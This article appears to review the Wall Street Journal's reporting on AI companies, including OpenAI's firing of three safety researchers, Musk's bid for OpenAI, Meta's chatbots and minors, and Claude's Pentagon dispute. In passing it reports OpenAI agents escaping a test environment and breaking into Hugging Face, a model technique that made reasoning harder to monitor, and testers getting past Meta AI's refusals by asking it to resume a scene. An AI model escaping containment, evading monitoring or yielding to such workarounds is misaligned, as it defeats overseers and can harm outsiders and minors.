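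Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and said afterwards that he was disappointed with what they offered. Within days the company promised to lower its reporting threshold and set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. It also acknowledged that it would have reported the account under its newer rules, and disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. Altman apologized to the town in April, and victims' families have sued. It is much less certain that a call in June would have prevented the killings, since the police already knew the attacker, had been to the family's home several times, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. Of all the Journal's stories about OpenAI, this one led most directly to a change in the company's practices.

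### The missed targets

Jin reported in late April 2026 that OpenAI had missed its own targets for users and revenue as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It had not reached its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and it had missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told colleagues she worried that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough.

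OpenAI called the article "prime clickbait." Altman and Friar said jointly that they agreed on buying as much computing power as they could. The clickbait complaint was about presentation. The disagreement was mostly about how to interpret the numbers, since a company can grow very fast and still miss an ambitious target.

Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent computing power to OpenAI, fell the day the report appeared, as did shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so anyone who wanted to bet against the company had to sell shares in its partners instead. The falls show that traders believed the report, or expected other traders to, but they aren't evidence that it was right.

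### Three researchers, four versions

The Journal's coverage of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 shows how much a story can change in three weeks.

In the first version, of October 1, the Journal attributed to its sources the claim that confidential information had gone to an outside safety organization, as Sinkewicz (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI acknowledged the dismissals on the record, telling the Journal that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." It gave CBS News the same explanation that day and spoke of a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

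The update that named Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni also added background that changed how people read the story. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, work in its offices for six days to study the models' behavior. An employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, joined them on contract. Korbak had said publicly that he was OpenAI's technical contact for the visitors. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that the Journal did not say the dismissals were connected to that work.

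Many readers made the connection anyway. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers." Nobody had yet reported what the information was, as Bot Mutiny noted, or whether it concerned a safety problem. The timing encouraged suspicion. Two days before the first report, The New York Times had written that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings. That same week, the company had cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns.

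The researchers gave their own account on October 8 in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. (A month earlier, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had asked OpenAI when that committee learned of the agents' break-ins and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.) The three denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on September 1 about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

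Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave different reasons for their dismissals in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said the company had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had never acted on her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she said, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

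Wang's case doesn't fit the Journal's first report well, because opening an email by mistake is different from passing secrets to an outside organization. Either OpenAI had other grounds for firing her or the report combined separate allegations. OpenAI's reply is consistent with both explanations. A spokesperson said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, and the company said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say which policies the three had broken.

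The fourth version was the Journal's long article of October 22 to 23. The Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) republishes it with an introduction saying the three researchers had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes the new details. The investigation reportedly began with the September article about Astra, which OpenAI treated as a possible leak. Its security team called the researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages.

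This is the first version with a named recipient and a plausible sequence of events. Greenblatt is known for his work at Redwood Research, so the "organization" in the original report may have been Redwood, though many people had assumed it was METR. But the headline goes further than the evidence, because it presents the chats as the reason the three lost their jobs, while the summary describes a suspicion about what was in them.

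The two sides disagree less about the facts than their statements suggest. The researchers' letter says that Balesni shared materials after removing sensitive details. The dispute is about whether the materials were still sensitive and whether his managers had approved sharing them. The letter says that he kept his managers informed and had support from directors and executives. Emails or meeting notes could confirm that, but the Signal messages may no longer exist.

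OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 on a similar charge. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The similarity between the two firings could mean either that OpenAI punishes contact with outsiders or that it has consistently enforced a strict confidentiality rule.

The letter's authors feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or reduce METR's access. On October 9, the company said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors and would announce the details in the coming weeks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

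## What has the Journal reported about xAI and other AI companies?

The Journal's stories about xAI, the Elon Musk AI company that makes the chatbot Grok, are mostly about money, while its stories about OpenAI often describe arguments between executives and staff. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025 and became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026. Since October it has called itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

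### xAI's money and its executives

In April 2023 the Journal's Jin and Seetharaman reported that Musk had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada. The Financial Times reported the same day that he was planning a rival to OpenAI. Musk didn't announce the company until July, when he introduced it with 11 co-founders. The Journal was also first with several stories about xAI's funding. The most revealing was its July 2025 report that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, which meant that Musk was using one of his companies to support another. Seven months later SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, after merger talks that Reuters was first to report.

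The Journal's best story about how xAI is run, published in September 2025, reported that several executives had left after clashing with two of Musk's closest advisers over the company's management and finances. The advisers were Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, and the investor John Hering. Other outlets, including Reuters, CNBC and Business Insider, did much of the reporting on the exits of the 11 co-founders, all of whom had left by the end of March 2026.

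The Journal mostly followed others in covering Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The Information described Musk's plan for a giant supercomputer in May 2024, and the local chamber of commerce announced the site in June. Environmental campaigners drew attention to the gas turbines that power it, and in July 2026 Reuters reported that the second Memphis data center had 59 turbines without federal air permits. No outlet had an exclusive on xAI's merger with X, because Musk announced it himself.

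Grok's worst failures happened in public too. In July 2025 the chatbot praised Hitler in posts on X, and from that December it produced fake sexual images of women and children when users asked. In late February 2026 the Journal reported that, out of users' sight, officials at several federal agencies had warned about Grok's safety and reliability before the Pentagon agreed to allow it on classified systems. Because these warnings came from government, readers learned little about what xAI's own staff thought.

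### The device that Musk denied

On July 1, 2026, the Journal reported that SpaceX had shown investors a prototype of a handheld AI device before its shares began trading in June. According to *SpaceX showed investors an AI device before IPO; Musk denies it* (Riley, 2026), the Journal's anonymous sources described a device slimmer than an iPhone, with a Qualcomm chip and an operating system built around xAI's technology. SpaceX had reportedly warned investors that the device might never go on sale. Musk called the Journal's report "utterly false" minutes after Engadget published *Report suggests SpaceX is testing a handheld AI device* (2026).

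Musk gave no details, so he may have meant that there was no prototype, that investors had not seen it, or that the Journal had described it wrongly. His denial carries some weight because the head of a listed company takes a legal risk if he lies about something that matters to shareholders. But his record is mixed. In December 2025 the Journal reported that SpaceX was arranging a share sale that would value it at about $800 billion. Musk said it was inaccurate that the company was raising money at that price, but within a week SpaceX set a share price that implied about $800 billion. He was right only in that existing shareholders were selling, so the company raised no money.

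Musk had also denied a Reuters report in February 2026 that SpaceX was working on a phone linked to its Starlink satellites (Aurelius, 2026, *Elon Musk Clarifies*). The Journal's July story remains unresolved, since it relies on anonymous sources and Musk responded with only a two-word denial. Even if SpaceX never sells such a device, the Journal could still have been right about the prototype.

### The $97.4 billion bid

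On February 10, 2025, Jessica Toonkel and Jin reported that a group led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Their named source was Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer, according to Clark and Metz (2025) in *Altman says ‘no thank you’ to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*. Musk also gave the Journal a statement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI* (2025), which lists Valor Equity Partners and Baron Capital among the bidders. xAI backed the offer and might have merged with OpenAI afterwards. The New York Times confirmed the bid through two sources of its own in *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025) and credited the Journal with the news. The Journal was first largely because Musk's side talked to it, probably for the publicity.

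The price mattered because OpenAI was planning for the nonprofit to give up control in return for shares. A charity may not hand over its assets for less than they are worth, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can object if it does. But control of OpenAI had no market price, so before the outside offer the attorneys general would have had to rely mainly on estimates, including OpenAI's own. Jonathan Macey, a Yale law professor quoted in Dawn's *Musk-led group makes $97.4bn bid for control of OpenAI*, said that selling to somebody else for less would raise concerns about the interests of the nonprofit's intended beneficiaries.

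Whether the nonprofit's eventual stake of about 26 percent beats Musk's price depends on what the whole company is worth.

| Value of OpenAI | Value of a 26 percent stake | Share of Musk's offer |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (October 2024 funding round) | $41 billion | 42 percent |
| $300 billion (March 2025 funding round) | $78 billion | 80 percent |
| $375 billion (break-even) | $97.5 billion | 100 percent |
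| $500 billion (October 2025, when the deal closed) | $130 billion | 133 percent |

At OpenAI's valuation when Musk bid, a 26 percent stake would have been worth less than half of his offer, and a regulator could reasonably have asked why the board preferred the stake. By the time the deal closed, the stake was worth about a third more than the offer. The comparison is rough because Musk's group wanted to buy control, while the nonprofit ended up with both the shares and formal control.

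Altman replied on X with "no thank you" and an offer to buy Twitter for a tenth of the price. *‘OpenAI is not for sale’* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's directors unanimously rejected Musk's bid four days later. The company's chairman, Bret Taylor, called it Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition," and in April OpenAI countersued Musk, accusing him of trying to slow it down.

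There is good evidence for that view. Musk owned a competitor worth about half of what his group was offering, and he was already suing OpenAI. He lost that case in 2026 because he had filed too late. He also offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI abandoned its conversion. But Capacity's *Musk’s $97.4bn bid to buy OpenAI falls short* (2025) reports that Toberoff told the Journal the group would match any higher offer. Even if the bid was a tactic, it could still be informative about price, and the attorneys general could ask OpenAI for a better valuation without trusting Musk.

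### Meta's chatbots and minors

In April 2025 Jeff Horwitz reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) that chatbots on Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would have sexual conversations with users who said they were children. His reporting began with people familiar with warnings that Meta's staff had raised. The Journal then spent several months testing the bots in hundreds of conversations. It used accounts of different ages, including some registered on Instagram as belonging to 13-year-olds, and tested both Meta AI, the company's own assistant, and characters that users had created. Meta AI often refused or changed the subject, but the testers could regularly get around this by asking it to go back to the previous scene.

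Meta called the testing manipulative and the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." The objection is fair if the question is how often children have these conversations, since the Journal's testers were looking for failures and its article doesn't give the share of tests that went wrong. But it does little to rebut the claim that the safeguards were weak, because one Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even after a user claimed to be 13.

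After seeing the findings, Meta also stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play and restricted explicit audio in the celebrity voices it had licensed. In the Journal's later tests, Meta AI still often engaged in sexual role-play with users who merely stated that they were underage.

The evidence about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is weaker. People familiar with the episode said that Meta loosened its rules after he complained that the team was being too cautious. A spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. Documents and employees support the narrower claim that he agreed to bar teenagers' accounts from user-created bots after senior executives lobbied him.

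Three days after publication, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg that the report had "appalled" them, in a letter published by Blackburn's office (2025). In late May the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) posted another letter to Meta, which cites Horwitz's article in its first footnote.

The bigger reaction came in August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1040* notes that Horwitz was writing for Reuters by then. He had obtained internal Meta rules that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta could less easily dismiss a written policy as hypothetical than the test results the Journal had published earlier. A letter to Meta from Senator Schatz's office (2025) cited his new reporting within days, and in September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others to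 explain how they protected children from harm by companion chatbots.

### Claude and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025. Anthropic wanted the terms to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

Semafor reported on this dispute before the Journal did. On January 16, 2026, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* that Hegseth had Anthropic in mind when he criticized AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars." On January 29, Hagey wrote in the Journal that the contract was at risk, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Artificial Intelligence Goes to War*. Her former colleague Seetharaman, with Jeans and Dastin, published much the same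 story for Reuters that day, *EXCLUSIVE-Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use*, which cites three people familiar with the matter. Matching same-day reports from two competing newsrooms are decent corroboration, though the newsrooms may have shared a source.

On February 13 the Journal was the first to report that the US military had used Claude in its January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir. In *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters said it could not immediately verify the story. In *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), Axios cited two sources who said the military had used Claude during the raid itself, but it could not confirm what Claude did or whether Palantir was involved. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon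 Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) says the Wall Street Journal article described AI-enabled targeting for the bombing of Caracas, but Axios's caution about Claude's role seems wiser.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic did after the raid. *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (Daily Sabah, 2026) says the Journal reported that an Anthropic employee had asked someone at Palantir how Claude was used. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was involved, in a way that suggested it might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. Pentagon officials treated the question as an objection, though a company can ask how a customer used its product without objecting. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz,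 2026), a New York Times article, says the Journal's story "inflamed earlier tensions."

Axios had the next two exclusives. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon might end its relationship with Anthropic. A day later, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that Hegseth was close to declaring the company a "supply chain risk," a label usually kept for foreign adversaries. He did so on February 27.

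The Journal then reported that US Central Command had used Claude in its strikes on Iran, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Journal's list of uses, which included "target identification." This part of the Journal's reporting is well supported. The Washington Post also reported that Claude had played a role, according to The National (2026), and Metz had two sources of his own for its use in the war.

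Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. In March Judge Rita Lin of San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, quoting a complaint in Pentagon records about Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press." In August she ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that restrictions built into a model could make a military operation fail. The dispute began at least four weeks before the Journal's story about the raid, but the story gave officials a concrete grievance.

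### Why reporters know more about OpenAI's decisions than xAI's

The Journal has reported on internal decisions more often at OpenAI than at xAI. It has described the directors' vote to dismiss Altman, Murati's screenshots, the staff debate over the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and the company's missed revenue targets. The nearest equivalent at xAI is the executives' clash with Birchall and Hering. The coverage of the two companies differs less in its use of documents, since the Journal had few for Altman's dismissal. Its Meta investigation quotes more of what employees wrote, and outsiders could have repeated its tests.

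Lawsuits explain less of the difference than one might expect. Musk's case mainly helped readers check what the Journal had already published about OpenAI. Musk also said under cross-examination that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok.

Staff turnover doesn't explain it either, because xAI lost all its co-founders in three years and OpenAI did not. What departing employees want to say probably matters more than how many leave. Several who left OpenAI believed it had betrayed a public mission and wanted people to know. Former xAI employees with shares had a reason to stay quiet before SpaceX went public, but OpenAI's employees had valuable shares too.

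Ownership is a better explanation. OpenAI's directors could dismiss its chief executive, so a serious disagreement created two camps that both had reason to talk to reporters. Musk controlled xAI, so people who disagreed with him could do little but leave. Even a formal change in xAI's obligations attracted little notice. The company had dropped its status as a public benefit corporation by May 2024, but CNBC did not report this until August 2025.

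xAI's finances are now easier to report on than OpenAI's, because SpaceX has to publish its results. Fortune (2026) covered them in August. SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. OpenAI's missed targets became public only because people talked to Jin. But SpaceX's accounts don't show why executives left or whether anyone objected to releasing Grok. Reporters still need sources inside the company to learn that, and the Journal's reporters have spent much longer cultivating sources at OpenAI.
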